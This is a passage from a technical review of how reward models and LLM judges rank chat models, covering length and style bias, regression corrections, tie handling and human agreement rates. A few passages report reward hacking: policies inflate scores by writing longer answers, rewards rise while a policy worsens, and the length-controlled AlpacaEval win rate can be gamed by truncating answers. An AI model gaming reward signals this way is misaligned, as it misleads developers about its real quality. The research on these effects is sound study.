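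Wang and colleagues found signs of such shortcuts in scalar reward models. They built reward models of four sizes, from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, from Qwen2.5 models and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest produced the best chat model on Arena-Hard when scores were adjusted for style, and about 3% higher accuracy on a maths competition than the smallest. With the smallest reward model, the policy raised its scores largely by writing longer answers.

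Wang and colleagues report that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produce poor policies, but that the highest score doesn't guarantee the best policy. The four reward models in this experiment scored between 92.0 and 95.2, with larger models scoring higher, and the largest trained the best policy on Arena-Hard. But the small gaps between their scores gave little indication of how differently they would behave. Training with the smallest became unstable after about 350 steps, and extra safeguards extended this to 950, while training with the largest needed none.

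### When ranking is the right test

Training does compare chat models, because the policy changes with every update. After several hundred updates, the policy is in effect a new chat model, and if its average score is higher, the reward model ranks it above the old one. RRM-32B ranked two versions of the same chat model in the wrong order when its rewards rose as the policy got worse.

Model-specific bias can matter in training because a bonus cancels only if all the policy's answers receive it equally. Suppose a reward model overrates the style of Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, and one answer in a group resembles that style. The bias then distorts comparisons among the policy's own answers as well as comparisons between chat models. That answer gets a higher advantage, and the policy moves toward the style with each update.

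PPE's ranking test may be weak because of the chat models it uses. A reward model's ability to rank 20 chat models from different developers is little evidence that it can rank successive versions of one policy. A test on successive versions might predict training results better, but none of these experiments included one.

Other uses require comparing whole chat models. Arena's AutoEval is built to rate them, and a developer choosing between two finished versions needs to know which is better overall. High accuracy within a single chat model's answers isn't enough for this, because a constant bonus to one model can decide the result. Reward variance also matters less, since the comparison uses average scores or wins and doesn't depend on training speed.

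Data filtering can require a reward model to compare answers from one chat model or from several. In rejection sampling, a developer generates many answers with one chat model and keeps the highest-scoring ones for further training, so the reward model only has to rank that model's answers. But developers also pool answers from several chat models. A reward model that overrates one of them will then select too many of that model's answers, even if it perfectly ranks the answers within each chat model's set.

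## How much of a score gap is length and style

Length and formatting are the most studied sources of model-specific bias. People tend to prefer longer answers with lists and bold text, and reward models learn this preference from them. Chat models differ in how they write, so part of the gap between two models' scores may come from length and formatting. This hardly matters when one chat model is far better, but it can determine which ranks higher when two are close, because the effect of style doesn't shrink with the gap in quality.

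### Adjusting by regression

The usual remedy is to estimate the effect of style together with the chat models' strengths, and then take it out. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) did this for human votes on Arena, but the same steps work for a reward model's verdicts:

1. For each pair of answers, count the tokens, headers, lists and bold passages.
2. Turn each count into a relative difference, (A − B) / (A + B), and put the four differences on a common scale. Call them z₁ to z₄.
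3. Fit a Bradley–Terry model with four extra terms, one for each difference.
4. Rank the chat models by strength alone, which amounts to setting all four differences to zero.

The model in step 3 is

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

where β is a chat model's strength and each γ is the effect of one style feature. Dividing by the sum in step 2 makes a difference count for more when the answers are short. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens get a relative difference of 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens get only 0.02.

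Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the common scale is standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival wins 56% of votes, equivalent to a lead of 43 Arena points. Few chat models write that much more than their rivals on average, but even a fifth of a standard deviation adds about 9 points, more than the gap between first and second place in November 2026.

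The order of two chat models, A and B, flips in this invented example. A reward model compares them on 10,000 prompts, and A usually writes more. For simplicity, z is 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is.

| | Prompts | Reward model prefers A | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 8,000 | 4,400 | 55% |
| B's answer is longer | 2,000 | 800 | 40% |
| **All prompts** | 10,000 | 5,200 | 52% |

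The two shares give two equations:

β_A − β_B + γ = ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20

β_A − β_B − γ = ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41

Adding them and halving the result gives β_A − β_B = −0.10, so γ is 0.30. At equal length, A would win 47% of the comparisons and would go from 14 Arena points ahead of B to 18 behind.

The adjusted gap is also less certain than the raw one, because it depends heavily on the 2,000 prompts where B wrote more. Matching the raw gap's precision would take about 60% more prompts. If A's answer had been longer by the same amount on every prompt, data from this pair alone couldn't separate strength from length. LMSYS avoids this problem by estimating a single set of style effects from votes on all the chat models, which assumes that a longer answer helps every chat model equally.

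### How the Arena ranking changed

The table shows some of the rank changes that LMSYS reported for August 2024. Chat models can share a rank.

| Chat model | Unadjusted | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August test version) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
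| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Five chat models shared sixth place before the adjustment and ranged from fourth to eighteenth after it. The leader, ChatGPT-4o-latest, stayed first. So the adjustment mostly reordered chat models that were nearly tied in the raw votes.

Claude 3 Opus gained more from adjusting for formatting than from adjusting for length, although length has the larger coefficient. The features overlap, so their effects are hard to estimate separately. Answers with lists also tend to be long, so when length was left out of the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, over three times its value with length included.

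Arena still uses this method. Its *FAQ* lists style control as one reason for choosing the Bradley–Terry model, which can easily include extra features. Style control seems to be the default for ordinary chat, since Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records an exception for the search leaderboard in August 2025, on the grounds that style affects votes differently there. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. In May 2026 Arena added corrections for two more biases. It had found them in votes from a new kind of battle that interrupts a user's chat with a single model. Voters favoured the answer on the left, as well as answers by models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

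### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, made a similar adjustment to the verdicts of an LLM judge. AlpacaEval's judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which also wrote the baseline answers. Dubois and colleagues model the chance that chat model m beats baseline b on prompt x as

σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ_m · tanh(length difference / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · g_x)

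The first two symbols represent strengths. The length term divides the length difference by its standard deviation s and passes it through tanh, a function that levels off at 1, so a difference of three standard deviations counts only 1.3 times as much as a difference of one. The last term adjusts for prompts that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline. To get the length-controlled win rate, they delete the length term and average what remains over all prompts. Unlike LMSYS, they estimate a separate length effect φ for each chat model.

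They also tested the adjustment by asking the same chat models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Win rate and prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, concise | 22.9 | 13.7 | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| Raw, normal | 50.0 | 18.3 | 15.8 | 15.7 |
| Raw, detailed | 64.3 | 24.6 | 23.2 | 24.4 |
| Adjusted, concise | 41.9 | 23.0 | 21.6 | 18.2 |
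| Adjusted, normal | 50.0 | 23.7 | 30.2 | 25.3 |
| Adjusted, detailed | 51.6 | 23.2 | 33.8 | 30.3 |

With normal prompts, the last three chat models had raw win rates within 3 points of one another, and Mixtral led. After the adjustment, Mixtral came last of the three, 6.5 points behind GPT-4. Claude 2.1 would also have passed Mixtral in the raw order if Claude's prompt alone had included a sentence telling it to give more detail.

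The adjustment worked almost perfectly for Mixtral but not for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose adjusted win rate still varied by 12 points, down from 14. When told to be concise, GPT-4 still fell below Mixtral. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in quality, because a model told to be brief can leave out useful things. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also found that the adjustment was incomplete for a version of Llama 3 8B trained to obey length limits, whose length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested.

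Across 38 chat models, length control raised the Spearman correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). At the time, Arena did not adjust its ratings for style. If removing the effect of length brings a judge closer to unadjusted human votes, length probably influenced the judge more than it influenced the voters.

A developer can also exploit the adjustment. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where the full answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers always lost and those of similar length usually won, so the regression attributed the losses to length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. Penalizing large length effects reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%. The same error could occur unintentionally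 with a chat model that writes little when it can't answer a question.

### When length is part of quality

These adjustments can also remove real differences in quality, because people often like long, structured answers for good reasons. A chat model that explains its reasoning step by step will write more and will also be right more often. Regression can't separate these two effects, so it attributes some of the benefit of better reasoning to length and underestimates the chat model's strength. LMSYS gives this example and describes its analysis as observational.

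In PPE, the link between length and quality depends on the task. A length-only baseline, which always prefers the longer answer, agreed with about 60% of human votes on both easy and hard prompts. But its ranking of the 20 chat models had a Spearman correlation with the human ranking of 0.59 on hard prompts and 0.66 on coding prompts, and only 0.09 on easy ones. Chat models that wrote more tended to be better on hard prompts but not on easy ones, so a full adjustment for length could remove much of a real difference on hard prompts.

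Frick and colleagues also ran the baseline on questions with checkable answers. Each pair contained one right and one wrong answer from the same chat model, so guessing would score 50%, and the baseline averaged 46%. It was close to chance on maths, science, general knowledge and instruction following, but on short programming problems the longer answer was right only 31% of the time. This is consistent with the result for coding prompts, which compares different chat models. A chat model that usually writes more may be stronger, even though an unusually long program from any given model is more likely to be wrong. Trained reward models did better than the baseline, averaging between 56% and 69%, but InternLM2-7B-Reward scored only 44% on the programming problems.

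Human preference is not a reliable measure of substance either. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. These judges penalized answers less for factual errors than for being too short.

Whether to adjust depends partly on the question. Raw win rates show which chat model people prefer as it comes. Adjusted ones estimate which they would prefer if both wrote in the same style, which is more useful to a developer who can change the style with an instruction. But if the aim is to predict human votes with a reward model, neither is quite right. The reward model should keep as much taste for length as people have and lose only the excess. Suppose γ_H is the effect of length on human votes, γ_R is its effect on the reward model's verdicts, and z is the average difference in length between two chat models. The bias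 is then

(γ_R − γ_H) · z

Fitting the same regression to human votes and to reward model scores on the same answers would give length and style coefficients for each. Comparing them requires a common scale, because a reward model that produces larger score gaps has larger coefficients for every feature.

This matters for AutoEval, which combines a reward model's votes with human ones. Arena says that AutoEval follows its usual ranking method exactly, which presumably includes style control, but it doesn't report how strongly the reward model responds to length. If the fit uses one length effect for all votes, the far more numerous human votes will largely determine it. Suppose the length effect is 0.25 for people and 0.40 for the reward model. A new chat model whose answers are half a standard deviation longer than its rivals' would then keep an undeserved advantage of 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075,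 or about 13 Arena points. AutoEval's reported accuracy suggests that the real advantage is usually smaller.

A reward model can also favor length less than voters do. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward agreed with 63% of votes when the shorter answer had won and 59% overall, and it was the only one of PPE's 13 trained reward models to agree more often on those votes than overall. It seems to favor length less than voters do, so removing its remaining preference for length would move it further from their judgments.

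### Changing the style of an answer

Regression relies on answers that happened to differ in length. Rewriting an answer to change only its length gives better evidence of cause and effect, because the prompt and most of the content stay the same. If the rewrite changed nothing else and the reward model scores it higher, better reasoning can't be the explanation.

Language models do this rewriting, and they also make unintended changes, such as smoothing the wording. A method called RATE corrects for these changes by rewriting twice. Suppose a reward model scores a short answer 1.0 and a longer rewrite 1.9. The language model then shortens the longer version, and the result scores 1.5. Comparing the original with the longer version suggests that length adds 0.9 to the score. Comparing the two rewrites, which should both contain the unintended changes, gives a difference of only 0.4, so the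 other 0.5 came from the rewriting itself.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE to test four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data. They made 100 pairs of answers for each of five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. Three people judged each pair. The researchers then compared the reward models with the human majority on two measures: how often each preferred the answer with more of the feature, and how often they disagreed about a pair.

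The gap between reward models and people differed greatly by feature:

- **Structure:** Models preferred the version with a list about 90% of the time, but so did people. The two disagreed on only 13% of pairs.
- **Flattery:** Reward models liked it slightly less than people did, though they disagreed on 41% of pairs.
- **Length:** Models chose the padded version about 60% of the time, and disagreement was again substantial.
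- **Jargon and vagueness:** Reward models liked both much more than people did, and disagreed with them on more than half the pairs.

The reward models' strongest preference, for lists, was therefore their least biased, and removing it completely would make them less like people. How often a reward model disagrees with voters is a separate measure from the difference between their overall preferences. For example, if a reward model and the voters each prefer the flattering version half the time, but on different prompts, they can disagree often without the reward model favouring a chat model that flatters. The difference in overall preference matters more for ranking chat models, and it averaged 20.5 percentage points over the five features.

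Some of this excess may come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used jargon, labellers chose it 54% of the time. A reward model can turn this weak preference into a strong one. Across the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward model's choices.

RM-Bench, the benchmark on which CHARM's correction improved accuracy, tests whether reward models pick the correct answer when style varies. Each prompt has a right answer and a subtly wrong one, each written in three versions: short, long, and long with formatting. Comparing each right version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons. In the three where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, leading reward models of 2024 scored slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

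A rewriter may change more than the intended feature, and the second rewrite doesn't cancel those extra changes. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the padded answer about the benefits of exercise is longer, but it is also more technical and specific because it mentions jogging for 30 minutes a day and lower cortisol levels. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) describes a similar side effect in chat models, which also seem less expert when instructed to be concise. Vagueness can't be isolated even in principle, because a vaguer answer contains less information.

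A rewrite experiment also measures the effect of a large, artificial change, while two real chat models may differ in length by much less. To estimate how much of their score gap is due to style, a researcher would have to scale the measured effect to the natural difference between them, or rewrite both models' answers to the same length and format and score them again. With the second approach, the new scores could reflect the rewriter more than the models. With only 100 pairs per feature, each preference rate also has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish chat models that are close in quality.

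### Removing the bias from the reward model

Developers can try to train a reward model that ignores style instead of adjusting the scores afterwards. This also helps when the reward model is used to train a policy. In the Nemotron-Cascade experiment, the smallest reward model led its policy to write longer answers. Dubois and colleagues describe earlier methods that make a reward model predict an answer's length as well as its quality, so that training can separate the two. Fein and colleagues' method, mentioned earlier, instead acts on the reward model's internal state.

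Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers in which neither showed a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these new pairs and ordinary ones from Arena. The new pairs teach the reward models that an answer with more jargon can still be the worse one.

After retraining, the average difference between the reward models' preferences and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, while RewardBench scores hardly changed. Disagreement on single pairs fell by 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but by only 3 for length. Disagreement rose from 13% to 17% for structure and from 41% to 44% for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both increases to overcorrection, since the original reward models had favored these features no more than people did. A developer therefore needs to measure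 human preference for a feature before training against it. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the retrained models on RewardBench but not on rankings of chat models, so the experiment doesn't show whether they rank closely matched chat models any better.

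## Score spread, small gaps and ties

Ties, like style, can make a small gap unreliable. A scalar reward model gives almost any two answers different scores, so it picks a winner even when the answers are equally good. When two chat models are close, these arbitrary picks can outnumber the real differences. Suppose models A and B give equally good answers to 80 of 100 prompts, A's answer is better on 11, and B's is better on 9. If a reward model ranks the 20 unequal pairs correctly but scores B's answer higher on 44 of the 80 equal pairs, B wins 53 to 47.

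### Which judges give ties

In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) counted ties between translations of the same sentences by 13 to 15 machine translation systems. Expert translators had rated the translations by marking errors. Metric-X and COMET-22 are trained metrics that output a continuous number, as scalar reward models do. The two GPT judges are general language models prompted for a score.

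| Source of the scores | Tied pairs, English–German | Tied pairs, Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| COMET-22 | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 60.3% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4 as judge | 69.6% | 46.9% |
| Human raters | 53% | 42% |

In about three-quarters of the human ties, neither translation had any errors. Deutsch and colleagues expect such ties to become more common as systems improve. The same probably applies to chat models, at least on easy prompts.

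Gera and colleagues found the same split among judges of chat models. Each reward model's scores formed a single peak with no ties. LLM judges often gave tied scores, and did so more when they chose among five labels than when they gave marks from 0 to 100. Many chat models then had the same median mark, so medians couldn't rank them. Using the judge's probability of answering "yes" produced finer scores, but most were so close to 0 or 1 that the gaps were tiny.

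A difference in the third decimal place is enough to rank one response above another, but it may reflect only word choice. A reward model that never ties is therefore not necessarily more precise.

### Why spread is not resolution

The spread of a reward model's scores depends on their units, so a wider spread doesn't mean the reward model is better at telling chat models apart. Multiplying every score by ten makes every gap ten times as large but leaves the chat models in the same order by mean, median or win rate. It does change the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula derives from the scores. A lead of 0.2, which implies a 55% chance of being preferred, becomes a lead of 2, which implies 88%. This matters for methods like AutoEval that use those probabilities as fractional votes.

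A wide spread can also come from the prompts. If a reward model scores every answer to an easy question high and every answer to a hard one low, its scores will vary a lot without separating any chat models.

A better measure uses the difference between the two chat models' scores on each prompt, d = r(x, A) − r(x, B), and divides the mean difference by its standard deviation:

ratio = mean of d / standard deviation of d

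Prompt effects cancel in d, and the units cancel in the division. In this invented example, two reward models compare A and B on five prompts:

| | Differences (A minus B) | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 4, −3, 5, −2, 1 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| Reward model 2 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

Reward model 1's score gap is five times as large as reward model 2's, but its direction changes from prompt to prompt. Reward model 2's gap is small but in the same direction every time, and multiplying that model's scores by ten would leave its ratio at 2.0.

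For close chat models, the ratio of the mean score difference to the standard deviation of the differences is far smaller. If the differences follow a bell curve, a ratio of 0.05 means a win rate of 52%, or a lead of about 14 Arena points. At that ratio, it takes about 1,600 prompts for the mean difference to reach two standard errors.

The ratio measures consistency, and a reward model can be consistently wrong. In the earlier example of a constant bonus, B's false lead has a ratio of 0.1, twice that of A's true lead (0.05). The ratio indicates how many prompts a comparison needs, but checking whether the right model is ahead requires human judgments.

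The ratio also differs from reward variance, which concerns the answers of a single chat model.

### Decisiveness

When Gera and colleagues calculated bias, they first corrected for each judge's general exaggeration of win rates, which they call decisiveness and measured on 968 pairs of chat models. When people preferred the stronger chat model about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B, used as an LLM judge, tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time.

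The curve they fitted for this correction is the cumulative distribution function of a symmetric beta distribution, and a single parameter, α, sets its shape. At α = 1 it is a straight line, so the judge's win rates match human ones on average. Above 1 it becomes an S that pushes win rates toward 0% and 100%, and below 1 it pulls them toward 50%. For α = 2 the formula is simple:

judge's win rate = 3w² − 2w³, where w is the human win rate

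The table shows what the curve predicts.

| Human win rate | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 62% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 73% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 98% |

The eight reward models had an α between 1.39 and 2.49. LLM judges varied much more, from 0.60 for Llama-3.1-8B judging by the probability of a "yes" to 5.49 for GPT-4o choosing among five labels.

Decisiveness can be useful because, as Gera and colleagues point out, more extreme win rates make it easier to identify the better chat model from a small set of answers. With α = 2, a lead near 50% grows by half, so detecting it takes fewer than half as many comparisons. Exaggeration also does little harm to a ranking. The squared error in a judge's win rates had almost no relation to how well the judge ranked the chat models (a correlation of −0.19), because most of the errors favoured the stronger model in a pair.

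But α is unreliable for close pairs. The fit weights each pair by how far the judge's win rate is from 50%, so pairs with win rates near 50% have almost no influence on α.

Across all 48 judges, decisiveness (α) had a correlation of 0.55 with ranking quality. Among the eight reward models alone, the correlation calculated from the published figures is −0.53. Eurus-RM-7B was the most decisive of the eight and the worst at ranking. With so few models, the true correlation could well be zero, but there is no sign here that more decisive reward models are better at ranking.

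Leaving ties out of the win rates may explain part of the pattern among LLM judges, since the five-label format produced the most ties and also tended to give the highest α. If a judge records 40 wins, 15 losses and 45 ties for a chat model, the win rate is 62.5% when each tie counts as half a win, but 73% when ties are left out, which makes the judge look more decisive. This can't explain the reward models' results, because the reward models never produced ties.

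Gera and colleagues suggest two explanations for decisiveness in general. One is that human votes are noisy because they come from many people with different tastes. If a flawless voter would prefer the stronger chat model 90% of the time, but one vote in eight is accidentally reversed, the human win rate is 80%. A judge without that noise would correctly report 90%. The other is that judges recognise strong chat models by surface cues and reward those cues on every prompt.

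They think the variation between judges supports the second explanation, though they don't consider it settled. The variation is weak evidence, because judges also make random errors. A judge that makes more of them will have a lower α, even if no judge relies on surface cues.

Across all 48 judges, decisiveness was unrelated to bias spread, which measures how unevenly a judge treats different chat models. But among the eight reward models, the published figures give a correlation of 0.85 between the two. This may be because rewarding particular features strongly makes a reward model both decisive and biased. A simpler possible explanation is that when a reward model's scores are less noisy, a given bonus for one chat model changes more verdicts, just as a given difference in quality does. In either case, a decisive reward model can exaggerate a lead that comes from bias as easily as one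 that comes from quality.

### Gaps between equally good answers

RewardBench 2 is one of the few benchmarks to test what reward models do when several answers are equally good. Its Ties subset has 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones. Malik and colleagues wrote the prompts with help from language models and checked the answers by hand. According to the benchmark's instructions, as copied by the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms, LLM judges have to rate each answer separately because some prompts have more than 20, too many to compare at once.

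The score is a weighted combination of two tests:

- **Accuracy:** every right answer must score higher than every wrong one.
- **Margin:** the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest right answers.

Suppose a reward model gives "red" 2.0, "green" 1.7 and "violet" 1.6, and gives the highest-scoring wrong answer, "pink", 0.9. It passes both tests, because the gap between violet and pink (0.7) is larger than the gap between red and violet (0.4). Another reward model gives the same four answers 5.0, 3.0, 1.5 and 1.0. All the right answers score higher than pink, but the gap between violet and pink (0.5) is smaller than the gap between red and violet (3.5), so it fails the margin test. Multiplying all the scores by ten wouldn't change either model's results.

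The margin test is relevant to chat models because some pairs of answers are equally good, as in the opening example. If the score gaps between such answers are small compared with gaps that reflect quality, they have little effect on an average score, and a user can treat them as ties. If they are large, they can distort the average, and a user can't treat them as ties without also ignoring real differences in quality.

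The table shows some of the scores Malik and colleagues reported in 2025. The paper lists the two LMUnit models with the LLM judges.

| Model | Overall | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit, built on Qwen2.5-72B | 82.1 | 90.1 |
| LMUnit, built on Llama-3.1-70B | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 76.1 | 88.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | 67.4 |
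| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 76.5 |

The overall leader was therefore not the best at handling ties. However, it may trail the LMUnit models partly by chance, because a score around 81 on only 102 prompts has a margin of error of roughly 8 points. URM, the best of Gera and colleagues' reward models at ranking chat models, had only a middling Ties score.

Larger models usually did better. Trained on the same data, a reward model built on Tulu scored 61 at 8 billion parameters and 83 at 70 billion. Training data could matter as much as size. The best reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62 after training on Tulu's preference data, 56 after training on Skywork's, and 88 after training on both. Combining the two datasets had a much smaller effect on Llama-based models.

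Judging answers to these prompts is much simpler than comparing leading chat models, because the answers are plainly right or wrong, while two long answers to an open question may differ slightly in several ways at once. A high Ties score shows that a reward model's arbitrary preferences are small compared with an outright error, but they may still be large compared with the difference between the first and second chat models on Arena.

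### Turning small gaps into ties

The simplest way to get ties from a reward model is to treat any score gap below a chosen threshold as a tie. Tie calibration, which Deutsch and colleagues proposed for translation metrics, chooses the threshold from human judgments. It tries every score gap in the data as the threshold and keeps the one that gives the most correct verdicts, counting a tie as correct only if people also called the pair a tie.

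Here is an invented example with five pairs:

| Gap in scores | Human verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Tie |
| 0.10 | Tie |
| 0.20 | The lower-scoring answer is better |
| 0.30 | The higher-scoring answer is better |
| 0.80 | The higher-scoring answer is better |

Without a threshold, only the last two verdicts are correct. A threshold of 0.15 turns the first two pairs into ties and raises the number of correct verdicts to four. A threshold of 0.35 also turns the fourth pair into a tie, a verdict people disagree with, so the number falls to three.

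On English–German translations, Metric-X had the highest accuracy after calibration, at 60.5%. Calling every pair a tie would have scored 53.4%, about 7 percentage points lower.

How ties are counted can also change which judge looks best. GPT-4 ranked first of 18 metrics under one version of Kendall's tau, fifteenth under a version that counts a judge's ties as errors, and sixth by calibrated accuracy. The same problem affects comparisons between LLM judges and reward models, since only LLM judges tie often.

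A threshold may not work on new data. For the metric BLEURT-20, the best English–German threshold changed little between the 2021 and 2022 datasets. The Chinese–English threshold didn't carry over, and Deutsch and colleagues suspect this was because the share of human ties rose from 23% to 41%. A threshold fitted to votes on older chat models could fail in the same way as newer models become more alike.

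Thresholds can also make ties inconsistent when there are more than two answers. With scores of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 and a threshold of 0.5, the first answer ties with the second and the second with the third, but the third beats the first.

For ranking close chat models, the more serious problem is lost information. If A leads B by 0.2 on every prompt and the threshold is 0.5, every comparison is a tie and A's lead disappears. The threshold hides a real difference if A's answers are slightly better, but it removes a bias if the reward model just has an arbitrary preference for them. Tie calibration can't distinguish these cases, because human voters would call most such pairs ties in both.

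### Estimating the chance of a tie

A more gradual method estimates how likely a tie is at each gap. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, applied a version of the Bradley–Terry model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + θ·e^(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, and θ ≥ 1 sets how common ties are. Swapping the scores gives the chance that y₂ wins, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. When θ = 1, there are no ties and the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

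With θ = 2 and equal scores, each answer wins a third of comparisons and the other third are ties. If y₁ leads by 1 point, its chance of winning is 2.72 / (2.72 + 2) = 58%. The chance that y₂ wins is 1 / (1 + 2 × 2.72) = 16%, and the chance of a tie is 27% (the percentages are rounded). With a lead of 3 points, the chance of a tie falls to 7%.

Davidson proposed another version in 1970, in which the chance of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths. Its win rates among comparisons that don't tie are the same as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

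Most preference datasets don't allow ties, so labellers have to pick a winner even when they see no difference. Liu and colleagues prove that if labellers pick at random in these cases, an ordinary reward model learns score gaps that are too small, even with unlimited data. If labellers would call equally good answers a tie with probability t, the model learns small gaps at 1 − t² times their true size. These gaps shrink by 11% when t is one-third and by 44% when t is two-thirds.

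This shrinkage never changes which of two answers scores higher, so it doesn't affect rankings by win rate. It can change rankings by mean score, because large gaps shrink proportionally less than small ones. Suppose θ = 5, and A's answers should lead by 1 point on three prompts and trail by 2.8 on a fourth. A should then lead by 0.05 on average, but the reward model learns gaps of about 0.58 and 1.97, which puts A behind by about 0.05.

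The proof assumes that forced choices are random. If labellers who see no difference in substance tend to pick the longer answer, those choices also train the reward model to favour length.

### Training on ties and strength of preference

Liu and colleagues also tested their method in training, using DPO. They had no human data with ties, so they used two language models to find ties among the more than 160,000 pairs in HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic. Llama 3 70B found 847 and Qwen2 72B found 3,553. Training on these ties improved a small chat model, and the improvement grew as ties made up a larger share of the training data, as judged by the same two language models.

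They also corrected ordinary pairs for the predicted shrinkage, without using any tie labels. With θ = 5, the chat model trained with this correction beat one trained by standard DPO in 56% of decided comparisons with Llama as the judge and 54% with Qwen. But at θ = 5, the formula gives at least a 20% chance of a tie for gaps in the range that covers 84% of the dataset, while the language models labelled only 0.5% to 2% of pairs as ties. The correction may therefore have helped for some reason other than modelling ties accurately.

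Liu and colleagues describe this correction as a variant of training with a margin, which uses the strength of a preference:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m)

The margin m is large when the chosen answer is clearly better and close to zero when the two answers are almost equal. With m = 1, a 1-point lead has the same loss as a tie would without a margin, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. This should make the size of a gap more informative if the margins reflect real differences in quality.

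Margins require information that a plain choice between two answers doesn't contain. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) gets this information from judgments about which of two preferences is stronger. It can also come from rating each answer separately, with answers that get the same rating counted as tied. The reward model behind Arena's AutoEval also takes ties into account.

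Reward models can do well without a specialized loss function. Skywork-Reward-V2 used only the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and its 8-billion-parameter model still led RewardBench 2 overall and scored 81.2 on Ties. Its 4-billion-parameter model scored 67.4 on Ties, so a reward model's size and base model may affect how it handles ties as much as the loss function does.

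## How far human votes can settle which model is better

Most tests of reward models compare them with human votes, so they can't show that a reward model detects a difference too small for the votes to establish. People often disagree about which of two answers is better. Random disagreement limits how well a reward model can predict individual votes, but it averages out over many votes. Mistakes and tastes that voters share remain however many votes are collected, and they can change the ranking.

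### How often people agree

Agreement usually means the chance that two randomly chosen people pick the same answer to a randomly chosen question, as *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines it. Chiang and colleagues measured it by having experts judge two sets of Arena battles that visitors had already voted on. *VisionArena* (2024) did the same for questions about images, and *BigCodeArena* (2025) did so for programs that voters could run. Three studies had no public voters but compared reviewers with one another: *LegalRewardBench* (2026) on legal answers, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) on long research reports, and *Ideation Arena* (2026) on research ideas.

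| Study | Voter and reviewer agree | Two reviewers agree |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | 73–83% | 79% and 90% |
| *BigCodeArena* | 80% and 86% | 83% |
| *VisionArena* | 72% | 77% |
| *LegalRewardBench* | – | about 80% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | – | 71% |
| *Ideation Arena* | – | 57% |

The studies treat ties differently, so their figures are not strictly comparable. The *VisionArena* figures exclude ties, and including them lowers 72% to 56% and 77% to 59%. *Ideation Arena* counts a tie as half a vote for each side, which may partly explain its low figure.

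Chance also inflates raw agreement, because two people choosing between two answers at random still agree half the time. In *BigCodeArena*, 80.4% agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a larger effect for 21 LLM judges, whose agreement on the MT-Bench questions fell by 33 to 41 percentage points after correction for chance.

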